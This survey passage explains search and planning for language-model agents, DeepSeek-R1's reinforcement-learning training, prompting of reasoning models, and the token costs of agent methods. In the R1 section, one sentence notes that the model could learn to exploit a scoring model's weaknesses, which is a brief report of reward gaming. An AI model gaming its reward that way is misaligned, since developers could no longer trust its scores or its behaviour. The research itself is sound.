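Realistic websites are harder to search than WebShop because many more actions, such as posting a comment or adding an item to a list, change the site. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested search on WebArena and VisualWebArena. These benchmarks run working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites on the researchers' own servers, so the harness can reset them.

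The method is a best-first search. The program keeps a list of states it could visit and visits the one with the highest priority. The model is then given screenshots of the trajectory and rates the task as complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0). The state's score is the average of 20 such ratings. The model also proposes up to five next actions, and each resulting state joins the list with its parent's score as its priority. The search stops after 20 states, or sooner if one scores high enough, and the agent goes to the best state found.

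To return to an earlier page, the harness resets the site and repeats every action that led there, because the browser's back button may lose text the agent has typed or its position on the page. If an agent three clicks into a task visits five pages that are each one click further, the harness has to reset the site four times and repeat 12 clicks.

| Benchmark | Model | Without search | With search |
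|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama 3, 70 billion | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama 3, 70 billion | 7.6% | 10.1% |

In these runs the agent could take at most five actions per task. GPT-4o without search scored 19.8% on VisualWebArena when allowed 30 actions, so a longer single attempt didn't produce the same gain as search. In one task, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, returned to the homepage and lost track of the task. Search let it abandon unproductive paths and find the second product.

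As with LATS, much depended on the evaluator. Koh and colleagues swapped in different ones on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks:

| Evaluator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement per state | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 judgements | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

The last row uses oracle feedback and shows how much a better evaluator could add. Averaging 20 judgements instead of relying on one gained 8.5 points, which means many individual judgements must have been wrong.

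A simpler alternative is to complete several separate attempts and have the same evaluator pick the best. The success rate of this method levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. A small tree search, using about as much computation as five attempts, reached 32%, only a few tasks more. The larger search reached 37%. Choosing among finished attempts is also risky in practice, because the agent may have placed several orders by the time the evaluator compares them.

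Tree search doesn't remove this risk. Koh and colleagues propose a classifier that recognises destructive actions, such as placing an order, and stops the search from trying them. *WebOperator* (2025), a later tree search with safeguards on backtracking, reports 54.6% on WebArena with GPT-4o, against 37.2% for the best earlier tree search in its comparison. Koh's agents scored 19.2% but could take only five actions per task, so the gap between their score and WebOperator's is not a fair measure of how much the search itself has improved.

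### Predicting the result of an action

An agent can avoid having to undo actions by predicting their results before it takes them. A world model predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) use the same language model as the agent, which proposes actions, and as the world model, which describes the state each action would lead to. Their method, RAP (Reasoning via Planning), runs Monte Carlo tree search over these described states and never acts in a real environment.

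In Blocksworld, for example, the model reads a description of the stacks and writes how they would look after a move. The search gives higher rewards to moves to which the model assigns a high probability and to predicted states that satisfy more of the goal. The table shows the share of problems solved, grouped by the number of moves needed.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
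| LLaMA 33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA 33B, at least one of 10 chains correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA 33B, RAP with 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

The small model with RAP solved 64% of all the problems, and GPT-4 without search solved 48%. One problem required putting an orange block on a red one and meeting another condition. The chain of thought moved the orange block first, which made the other condition impossible to meet. RAP made the same mistake in its early rounds, but the low rewards led it to try a different order. It also chose only among moves that were legal in the predicted state, whereas a chain of thought could include illegal ones.

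Moves in Blocksworld are easy to predict because a few exact rules determine their results, but errors probably still accumulate over long plans. With a larger model, Llama 2 70B, and examples of mixed length, RAP solved 74% of the six-move problems but only 9% of the 12-move problems. Katz and colleagues showed that for a task with such simple rules, an ordinary program can also compute the next state without error.

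No program can compute what an unfamiliar website will do next, and there a language model's general knowledge is more useful. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, present WebDreamer, which looks ahead before each step:

1. The model proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, the world model describes in words how the page would change.
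3. The model scores each predicted result as complete, on track or incorrect, and the program averages several such scores.
4. The agent carries out the best action, reads the real page and starts again.

In one example, the candidate actions were clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. The model predicted the page that would follow each action and scored "Electronics" highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicked it.

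| Method, with GPT-4o | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time, without planning | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Koh's tree search | 26.2% | Not possible | Not possible |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

The last two benchmarks use live websites, which the harness can't reset. WebDreamer gained 11 tasks out of 100 on the first and about five out of 104 on the second, so only the first gain is reasonably clear. On VisualWebArena, tree search succeeded slightly more often but took far longer. These are the average times per task in seconds:

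| Site | Without planning | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified ads | 68 | 749 | 184 |
| Forum | 84 | 972 | 234 |
| Shop | 88 | 786 | 179 |

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the predictions were necessary. When the model scored the actions directly, without describing their results, it did only slightly better than it did without planning. So the description itself seems to help the model compare actions.

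WebDreamer did best when it predicted one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three. To look two steps ahead, the model has to choose an action on a page it has only predicted. It tended to choose actions that would complete the task, even if the predicted page didn't offer them. Every path then looked promising, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

GPT-4o is expensive to run for every candidate action, so Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter world model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions. It came within two points of GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

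Prediction reduces the number of risky actions an agent takes but can't make those actions safe. If WebDreamer wrongly predicts that a button only opens a preview, it can place an order by clicking the button, and it never goes back to an earlier state to undo the mistake.

### Saving copies of the environment

Code is easier to restore than a live website because programmers already use tools such as Git to save versions. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) stores each state of a code repository as a version in a tree. An agent that has edited the wrong file can return to the version before the edit without repeating its earlier work.

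SWE-Search also uses Monte Carlo tree search, with two extra terms in the selection formula:

UCT = V + C × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + α × e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ × √d

The first two terms are the value and the exploration bonus as before, where N(s, a) counts how often the search has taken action a in state s. The third term favours shallow nodes, so the search begins by trying a variety of approaches. The last term penalises nodes that are too deep, where d is the node's depth in the tree. The constants C, α, β and γ set the strength of each effect.

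The evaluator writes an explanation along with its score, and the agent reads the explanation when it tries again from the parent state. In one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the agent edited the code, ran tests that passed and declared the task finished. The evaluator gave this a low score because the tests missed some cases. The agent returned to the earlier state, wrote new tests, which failed, and then fixed the code. Without such explanations, the agent often repeated nearly the same action after going back.

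The table shows the share of 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, that each model solved.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 13.6% | 17.7% |

Antoniades and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 23%, but they appear to have divided each gain by the score with search. The usual calculation, which divides by the score without search, gives about 30%. The agent without search attempted each problem only once, so the gain includes any benefit from the extra computation used in search.

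A search may also find a correct fix and then submit a different one. When at least one proposed fix was correct, choosing by the evaluator's scores selected a correct one 73% of the time. Having several copies of the model debate up to five candidates raised this to 84%.

Saving the repository isn't enough to restore an earlier state if the agent has also installed a package, changed a database or started a server. *Returning to Development States* (2026) concludes that copies of the whole sandbox (the isolated machine in which an agent works) are most useful for such tasks, but not always better than simpler methods. *Planarian* (2026) extends SWE-Search with such copies and tests it on nine system-administration tasks.

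Copying speed matters because an agent may need hundreds of copies. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), agents that have to restart a tool from saved files either explore fewer alternatives or lose a lot of time and memory. *TimeTravelContainer* instead copies the tool while it is running. *DeltaBox* (2026) makes its copies while the agent is waiting for the model's next output, and can restore a recent one within milliseconds. It doesn't save a copy after actions that only read something. To return to such a point, it restores the last full copy and replays the read actions.

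### Letting the model choose where to resume

LATS and SWE-Search use a fixed formula to choose the next state. In *TreeFlex* (October 2026), Li, Cheng and colleagues at Meta point out that a numerical score doesn't specify what the agent should do from that state. In TreeFlex, the model chooses both the saved state and the work to do next.

One model alternates between two roles:

- **Reflection** sees the task and a short summary of every saved state. It chooses a state to resume and writes an instruction, such as to check one candidate answer. It also decides whether to accept a proposed solution.
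- **Execution** sees only the path to the chosen state and the instruction. It searches documents or edits code, then either saves a new state with a summary or proposes a solution.

When Reflection picks a state to resume, the harness restores that state's context and, for programming tasks, its repository. The search goes deeper if Reflection picks the latest state and branches if it picks an older one. Failed branches don't fill Execution's context, whereas a ReAct agent keeps its whole history in context.

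TreeFlex works without further training, but Li and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model carries out eight complete searches, and each search gets a score R of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training signal for a search is

A = (R − mean of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

Apart from small penalties for faulty steps, this signal applies to everything the model wrote during the search, including its choices of where to resume. The model receives no separate reward for branching.

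The first test compared TreeFlex with ReAct and FoldAgent on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions that require evidence from several documents. FoldAgent hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only a report from each. All three had the same context limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy over eight runs on 150 questions.

| Model | ReAct | FoldAgent | TreeFlex |
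|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, before training | 42.6% | 46.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 36.2% | 33.1% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 41.5% | 42.8% | 48.8% |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, TreeFlex led ReAct by 7.4 points before training and 7.3 points after. Since training barely changed the lead, the advantage seems to come from how TreeFlex organises the work. Raising ReAct's context limit to 254,000 tokens didn't close the gap, as it still reached only 42.7%. TreeFlex's lead was largest on harder questions. On those that an earlier ReAct agent had failed in all eight attempts, TreeFlex answered 13.4% correctly and ReAct 3.9%. Both answered more than 90% of the easy questions correctly.

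TreeFlex used much more computation to get there. These are the averages per run after training:

| | ReAct | FoldAgent | TreeFlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 829 | 1,990 | 5,677 |
| Searches | 3.4 | 9.3 | 20.7 |
| Documents opened | 2.0 | 3.5 | 9.7 |

It is fairer to compare TreeFlex with a vote among several ReAct runs. Five ReAct runs made 27 searches and document requests in total, close to the 30.4 of one TreeFlex run. Their vote was correct 44.0% of the time, compared with 48.8% for TreeFlex. TreeFlex still used somewhat more tokens, since the five ReAct runs would have written about 4,100. Repeated ReAct runs mostly found the same documents. Eight runs together opened 34% of the documents that contained the evidence, no more than a single TreeFlex run.

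For programming, Li and colleagues used the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They didn't test ReAct on these problems. With its original prompt, FoldAgent almost never created a branch, so they also wrote a prompt that told it to divide the repair into small steps.

| System | Solved before training | Solved after training | Minutes per run after training |
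|---|---|---|---|
| FoldAgent | 31.7% | 43.3% | 6.4 |
| FoldAgent with small steps | 49.5% | 45.2% | 10.0 |
| TreeFlex | 51.1% | 54.9% | 29.3 |

FoldAgent with small steps can't return to an abandoned branch, but before training it came within two points of TreeFlex. Most of TreeFlex's advantage over the original FoldAgent may therefore come from dividing the work into short pieces.

As TreeFlex improved with training, the share of its programming runs that returned to an earlier state also fell, from 43.0% to 12.2%. On BrowseComp-Plus, versions trained with slightly different objectives branched at very different rates but had similar accuracy. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, and the systems differ in their prompts and tools, so the experiments can't show exactly how much the ability to go back contributes.

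## Do models trained to reason still need these prompts?

In 2022, adding a one-sentence chain-of-thought prompt could more than quadruple a model's score on MultiArith. A reasoning model writes out its working without that prompt, because its developers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, and longer working led to more correct answers. This training replaces the chain-of-thought prompt, but it can't fully replace ReAct, Reflexion or tree search over actions, which also bring in information from outside the model.

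### How reinforcement learning produces long chains of thought

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team started from a model that had only learned to predict the next token, mostly of web pages and e-books. They first trained a version called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone. Its prompt told it to write its reasoning and then its answer, but not how to reason. Each training step works as follows:

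1. The program takes 32 questions with checkable answers and samples 16 outputs for each.
2. It scores every output by fixed rules. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. Outputs in the required format earn a further reward.
3. It turns each output's reward r into a training signal with the formula that TreeFlex also uses: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
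4. It adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

If four of the 16 answers to a question are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct answer gets A ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one gets A ≈ −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. So the method needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

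In the fourth step, the program maximises the average over all outputs of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

Here ρ is the probability of an output under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits ρ to a range around one, which discourages large changes in a single step. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy, and β sets the penalty for that distance.

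None of these rewards depends on the length of the reasoning or on whether the model checks its work. But over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million sampled outputs, the reasoning grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In one output, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "wait" several times and starts again from the original equation.

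The model already had some basis for this kind of reasoning in its original training data, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, including some answers by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues suggest that this data let the model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from.

R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team made the final model, R1, by first training on thousands of readable examples. They then alternated reinforcement learning with training on chosen outputs, including some from tasks like writing. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly more than R1-Zero.

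This training depends on reliable scores, which are hard to get for tasks like writing. The team used another model to score such outputs, but only in the last 400 training steps, because R1 could learn to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 improved little on those tasks. R1 couldn't use search engines or calculators, so it was not yet an agent.

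### Adding "think step by step" to a reasoning model

In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested the effect of asking models to think step by step. They used 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions and asked each one 25 times per prompt. The request raised accuracy by about three percentage points for the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini and lowered it by about three for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The responses took 20% to 80% longer. Models without reasoning training usually gained a little accuracy on average, but their answers became more variable.

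*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) found that a chain-of-thought prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's score from 55.2% to 49.0% on MHPP, a set of 210 hard Python problems. GPT-5 nano's score fell from 21.9% to 17.6% on MHPP and from 8.1% to 6.7% on another set. The differences on MHPP amount to 13 problems or fewer. Any one of the three differences could be chance, but all are in the same direction.

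The paper suggests that GPT-5 models work best when they write code directly, and that written reasoning gives them another chance to make mistakes. But OpenAI hides these models' reasoning tokens, so a model that seems to write code directly may have reasoned first. If so, a prompt asking for written reasoning made the model reason twice.

Even models that developers don't sell as reasoning models now need the prompt less. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes this to training data full of worked solutions. Its examples include Mathstral, a mathematics model that writes a complete solution when given only the problem. The effect varies between model families, though. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o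 less than they had helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes made its results worse. Qwen 2.5 still gained substantially from worked examples, including ones that show wrong reasoning next to right reasoning.

Guo and colleagues found that worked examples consistently lowered the performance of R1, a reasoning model, and they recommend describing the problem and the output format instead. This reverses the 2022 result, in which eight worked examples helped more than a single sentence added to the prompt.

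Developers give different advice about asking reasoning models to think step by step. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI told users to avoid "think step by step" with its early reasoning models. But *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) adds "Please reason step by step" to mathematics problems for DeepSeek's and Qwen's reasoning models, following those developers' guidelines. The phrase can therefore be part of a model's recommended prompt format even if it doesn't cause the reasoning.

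In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises against step-by-step instructions unless the exact path matters. Its documentation on reasoning models recommends that prompts for agents state what counts as done and how the model should verify its work. Such a prompt still guides the agent by specifying what feedback to use, but it leaves the steps to the model.

### Thinking between tool calls

An agent's model has to reason about observations that don't exist when it starts. For example, in Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, an agent with a calculator and a database has to work out the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and compare it with the monthly average.

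| Step | Thinking only at the start | Thinking between tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before any action | Plans to calculate, then check the database | Plans to calculate first |
| After the calculator returns 7,500 | Queries the database | Thinks about the result, then queries the database |
| After the database returns 5,200 | Answers | Compares the two numbers in a thought, then answers |

Both versions find that revenue is 44% above average, so the example shows where the thinking occurs but not that it helps. The right-hand column is the same loop as in ReAct, except that the developer supplies only the question and tool descriptions, with no example thoughts.

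Anthropic's earlier solution was closer to the original ReAct. It gave the agent a "think" tool, an action that only provided space for a thought. In most cases, Anthropic now recommends built-in thinking instead.

The model also decides when to think, as ReAct's household agent did. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that older Claude models thought on every request, within a token budget set by the developer, while newer ones may skip thinking when a request is easy. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn thinking off, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, and OpenAI's documentation gives the same rule for GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers therefore can't use these models to repeat the comparison between ReAct and an agent that only acts.

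### Who controls the earlier thoughts

In ReAct, each thought stayed in the context as ordinary text. With current models, whether a thought stays depends partly on the provider, whose rules distinguish between turns. A turn runs from a user's message to the model's final answer and may include many tool calls.

| Models | Earlier thinking in the same turn | Thinking from previous turns |
|---|---|---|
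| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | Stays | Anthropic removes it |
| Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models numbered 4.6 or higher | Stays | Stays by default |
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Stays | The model doesn't see it by default |
| GPT-5.6 | Stays | Stays by default, but the harness can exclude it |

These rules matter most when a task spans several turns. For example, an agent might read a code repository, rule out two of three possible causes of a bug and report the third. If the user then asks for a fix and the provider drops the earlier thinking, the model still has the files and its report, but may no longer have its reasons for rejecting the other two causes.

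A harness that manages its own history must also send the model's thinking back with each tool result. OpenAI provides this thinking in encrypted form. If the harness sends back only the visible messages, the agent loses its earlier reasoning, even if the model could have used it. Switching to another model family partway through a task can have the same effect.

Encryption also removes one of ReAct's advantages. In the ALFWorld example, a person corrected a failing agent by deleting a false sentence from one of its thoughts. Anthropic requires the harness to return Claude's thinking unchanged, and the readable version is only a summary that another model writes. A person can still correct the agent with a new message, but can't edit the thought that misled it.

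Recent Claude models can write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching, separate from their reasoning. In ReAct, the thoughts served as both reasoning and progress updates. Asking a model to include its reasoning in the answer may not work, because some Claude models can refuse requests that try to extract their internal reasoning.

### Can one long chain replace an outside search?

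A reasoning model can try and reject alternatives within a single chain, as R1 did in the Game of 24 example. Nobody has to choose the number of branches, and the model tends to write more for harder problems. Guo and colleagues contrast this with voting and Monte Carlo tree search. However, they note that R1 still reasons too long about some simple questions.

However, a rejected attempt stays in the model's context, whereas a tree search can continue from a copy of the context without it. Attempts within one chain also influence one another, so they are more likely to share a mistake than separately sampled chains are. Reconsidering within the chain also doesn't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as placing an order.

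R1-Zero's AIME results show that sampling independent chains can still help a reasoning model. A vote over 16 chains raised its score from 77.9% to 86.7%, a gain of between two and three problems on the 30-problem exam, but used about 16 times as many tokens. The result shows only the benefit of independent chains, because the program did not rate partial solutions or return to them.

Direct comparisons between a single long chain and a tree search are harder to find. In Game of 24, the reasoning models tested in 2025 did much worse than an ordinary search program. For agents, TreeFlex beat a vote among ReAct runs, but those runs produced too little text to show what a long chain could have done.

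Outside feedback can also correct mistakes that a reasoning model keeps making on its own, as in the cutting-stock case from DecompGym. A ReAct or Reflexion prompt without such feedback may add nothing, as in the smart-home experiments.

Providers' rules limit how developers can run an outside search on the newest models. LATS adds failed trajectories and advice to the context of later attempts. If a harness inserts such text before existing reasoning, OpenAI removes that reasoning on GPT-6.2 and later models, and the newest Claude models may reject the request. Continuing from an earlier point in the history should still work, since the text up to that point stays unchanged. Recent Claude models also don't let developers raise the temperature to make sampling more random, so a search has fewer ways to get varied candidates.

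### Reflection as a training target

Reflexion relies on a model to explain its own failures. Dong, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *Agent-Reflex* that such a model rarely questions a tool result that looks valid but is wrong. Their method trains an agent to notice and recover from failures during a task, so it needs neither a reflection prompt nor a second attempt.

They began by finding out how real tools fail. Of 177,700 tool results that they recorded, 24,510 were errors, which they sorted into eight types. They then built 557 simulated environments modelled on popular online tools, each with a database, working tools and programs that check whether a task is complete. Training has three stages:

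1. **Finding recovery rules.** Nine language models attempt the tasks while the environments randomly return errors. Another model compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes rules for recovering from common mistakes, 1,170 in all.
2. **Learning from corrected attempts.** The program restores the environment to the point just before an agent's first mistake, adds the relevant rule to the context and lets the agent continue. If the agent succeeds, the program stores the attempt without the rule. Other examples restart the whole task or include a correction from a simulated user.
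3. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent attempts tasks in a mixture of normal and faulty environments, and the program compares its scores within each group of attempts, much as in R1's training.

In the second stage, h is the agent's history before the mistake, κ is the rule and y is the rest of the attempt. The agent produces

y ~ π(y | h, κ)

but then trains on the pair (h, y). It learns to do without the rule what it could previously do only with it. This stage also relies on going back to an earlier state, as tree search does. A simulated environment allows this during training, so the deployed agent doesn't have to undo anything.

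Because a success score covers a whole attempt, the third stage adds a signal for each token. The program calculates how much likelier the token a would have been if the agent had seen the rule:

Δ = log π(a | h, κ) − log π(a | h)

Training makes the agent's tokens more likely, weighting each one by 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the change in the token's log-probability due to the rule. If β is 1, a token that the rule makes twice as likely gets a weight of two-thirds, and one that it makes half as likely gets one-third.

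Dong and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The first column of results gives the average score on five benchmarks for agents that use tools, including VitaBench and τ²-Bench. The last column gives scores on AgentNoiseBench, which disturbs the tools' results or the user's messages.

| Model | Five benchmarks | VitaBench | τ²-Bench | AgentNoiseBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
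| Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 11.4 | 26.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with Reflexion | 44.7 | 6.8 | 34.5 | 13.7 |
| EnvScaler | 50.9 | 15.8 | 37.9 | 18.2 |
| Agent-World | 53.6 | 14.5 | 54.6 | Not reported |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 17.5 | 62.1 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 37.7 | 80.0 | 55.8 |

Agent-Reflex scored 13.9 points higher than Reflexion on average, but much of this gain may come from practice with tools, since Reflexion involves no training. EnvScaler and Agent-World are fairer comparisons because they also train an 8-billion-parameter model in many simulated environments. Agent-Reflex beat EnvScaler by 7.7 points and Agent-World by 5.0.

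Removing any one part of the reflection training lowered the score on the τ²-Bench half of AgentNoiseBench from 45.9 to between 41.3 and 44.5. The examples of recovering from a mistake partway through a task mattered most. Even the weakest version scored far above EnvScaler's 27.1. Dong and colleagues didn't report a version with all the reflection training removed, so it isn't clear how much the environments and reinforcement learning would have achieved alone.

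Agent-Reflex's resistance to faulty tools improved less than its overall scores. When τ²-Bench's tools returned disturbed results, its score fell from 62.1 to 38.4, or 62% of normal. The original Qwen3-8B kept 54% of its normal score, and GPT-5.2 kept 75%. Most of Agent-Reflex's lead over the original Qwen3-8B with faulty tools therefore came from being better at the tasks even when the tools worked normally.

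## How much computation do these methods add?

Training can replace a reasoning prompt, but the reasoning still takes computation. A chain of thought adds output to a single model call. An agent makes many calls, and a tree search makes many more. The size of the increase depends on what one counts:

| Quantity | What it measures | What raises it most |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Text the model writes, including its thoughts | Long chains and repeated sampling |
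| Input tokens | Text the model reads, counted again at every call | Long agent runs |
| Model calls | Requests to the model | Tree search |
| Tool calls | Actions the harness runs | Search over actions |
| Waiting time | Seconds from the request to the answer | Slow tools, and steps that depend on each other |
| Energy | Electricity that the hardware uses | Long runs on large models |
| Price | What the provider charges | All the tokens, at different rates |

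These quantities don't rise together. Sampling 16 chains in parallel takes 16 times as many output tokens, but the user may wait hardly any longer. When a harness resets a website and replays earlier clicks, it adds tool calls and waiting time but no tokens. If a provider bills by the token, the price of a task is

price = c₁ × new input tokens + c₂ × reused input tokens + c₃ × output tokens + tool charges

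where each c is a price per token, and reused tokens are those the provider has already processed in an earlier call. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the researchers took such counts for coding agents from the usage record of each model call and averaged them over four runs per problem.

### An agent rereads its history at every step

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of P tokens, and each step adds d tokens of thoughts, actions and observations. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + d, and the last of T calls reads P + (T − 1)d. Together they read

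input = TP + d × T(T − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With P = 2,000 and d = 500, the totals are:

| Steps | Input tokens | Input tokens to process afresh with ideal caching |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42,500 | 6,500 |
| 20 | 135,000 | 11,500 |
| 40 | 470,000 | 21,500 |

Going from 20 steps to 40 doubles an agent's output but multiplies its input by 3.5, which is why agents usually take in far more tokens than they generate. According to *AgentStop* (2026), input tokens often outnumber output tokens by about ten to one when agents look up information.

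The formula also shows how much computation ReAct's thoughts add. If 100 of the 500 tokens in each step are a thought, the model writes 2,000 tokens of thoughts over 20 steps and reads them back as 19,000 input tokens. Without thoughts, the 20 steps would take 116,000 input tokens instead of 135,000. But an agent that finishes in 18 steps because of its thoughts reads only 112,500, so saving two steps more than offsets the extra input. A reasoning model that writes 1,000 tokens of thinking per step instead of 100 would read 306,000 tokens over 20 steps if all its thinking stayed in the context.

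Reflexion repeats the whole loop, so an agent that makes three attempts of 20 steps reads 405,000 tokens. If each reflection is 200 tokens long, the agent reads another 12,000 tokens in its second and third attempts, and the reflection model reads about 24,000 tokens of failed trajectories. Reflections account for only about 8% of the input. Most of the computation comes from trying again, which an agent that retried without reflections would also have to do.

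### What prefix caching does and doesn't save

When a transformer reads a token, each layer calculates values that later tokens will look up. Prefix caching stores these values, so that the next call can reuse them for the part of the context that hasn't changed. In the ideal case, the model processes each token of the history only once:

new input = P + d(T − 1)

For 20 steps this is 11,500 tokens, 91% fewer than the 135,000 that the calls contain.

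Reusing the other 123,500 tokens still takes memory and computation. The stored values take up GPU memory, and the model has to attend to all of them for every new token it writes. The provider may also charge for reused tokens. If it charged a tenth of the normal input price for them, the input for 20 steps would cost as much as 23,850 new tokens. Caching doesn't shorten tool calls, reduce the number of tokens the model has to write or make room for a longer history.

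The saving from reusing stored values depends on the start of the context staying exactly the same. If a harness puts the current time at the top of each prompt, or shortens an old observation, the model must reprocess everything from the change onward. Successive calls must also reach a server that holds the stored values. *Where Should Agents Live?* (Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents spread over several machines may have to process the full history at each step.

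### Counting calls in Tree of Thoughts

In Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts builds three levels of thoughts and keeps the five best states at each level. The program makes one proposal call for the starting numbers and five for each of the next two levels, or 11 in total. If each call lists m candidates, the search produces 11m new states. The model rates each state three times, for a total of 33m evaluation samples if the program removes no duplicates.

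In general, a search that keeps b states over T levels and takes v ratings of each new state needs

outputs = (1 + b(T − 1)) × (1 + m × v)

With eight candidates per proposal, this gives 275 outputs for one game, of which 264 are ratings. Keeping only one state per level would take 75 outputs, so the wider search needs 3.7 times as many. It raised the share of games solved from 45% to 74%. Some providers return several samples per call, so there can be fewer calls than outputs. If one call returned all three ratings of a state, the 275 outputs would take 99 calls.

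Yao and colleagues reported what GPT-4 cost them per game in 2023:

| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read | Price | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, best of 100 | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% |
| Chain of thought, best of 100 | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% |

Tree of Thoughts used fewer output tokens than 100 chains but cost over 50% more. The reported 1,400 input tokens is probably a misprint for about 14,000. Prices of 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens match the costs in the other two rows, but at those prices the search would cost only $0.37. With 14,000 input tokens, it would cost $0.75, which is close to the reported cost. A larger number is also more plausible because the search sends a new prompt for each of its many calls, while 100 chains can share one prompt.

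Per game solved, the search and the 100 chains both cost about a dollar. Both are far more expensive than a single chain, which takes about 67 output tokens, so the search wrote roughly 80 times as much. In the creative writing task, where the model chose among five plans and then five passages, the price rose from $0.07 to $0.32. Yao and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts can need 5 to 100 times as many output tokens as a chain of thought, depending on the prompts and the search algorithm. They suggest stopping as soon as the search finds a solution, which their program didn't do. (Graph of Thoughts cost 31% to 69% less than Tree of Thoughts when sorting 128 numbers.)

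### What LATS used per success

Searching over actions takes many more tokens, because each state contains observations as well as thoughts. Zhou and colleagues counted the tokens that three search methods used on HotpotQA when they found the right answer. These are the results with access to Wikipedia and up to 50 attempts:

| Method | Questions answered | States per success | Tokens per success |
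|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 49% | 84 | 210,215 |
| RAP | 54% | 71 | 176,500 |
| LATS | 63% | 67 | 173,290 |

LATS used 18% fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts but only 2% fewer than RAP. All three methods used about 2,500 or 2,600 tokens per state, so LATS saved tokens by visiting fewer states.

These averages understate the computation a typical question takes because they leave out failed searches, which use every allowed attempt. They also depend on oracle feedback, which ends each search at the first right answer. A deployed agent with a different stopping rule might keep searching long after finding it.

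### Five methods on the same hardware

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most complete measurements of these methods. It compares chain of thought, ReAct, Reflexion, LATS and LLMCompiler, which plans several tool calls together and starts running them before the plan is complete. The tasks came from HotpotQA, WebShop, MATH and HumanEval, though not every method suited every task.

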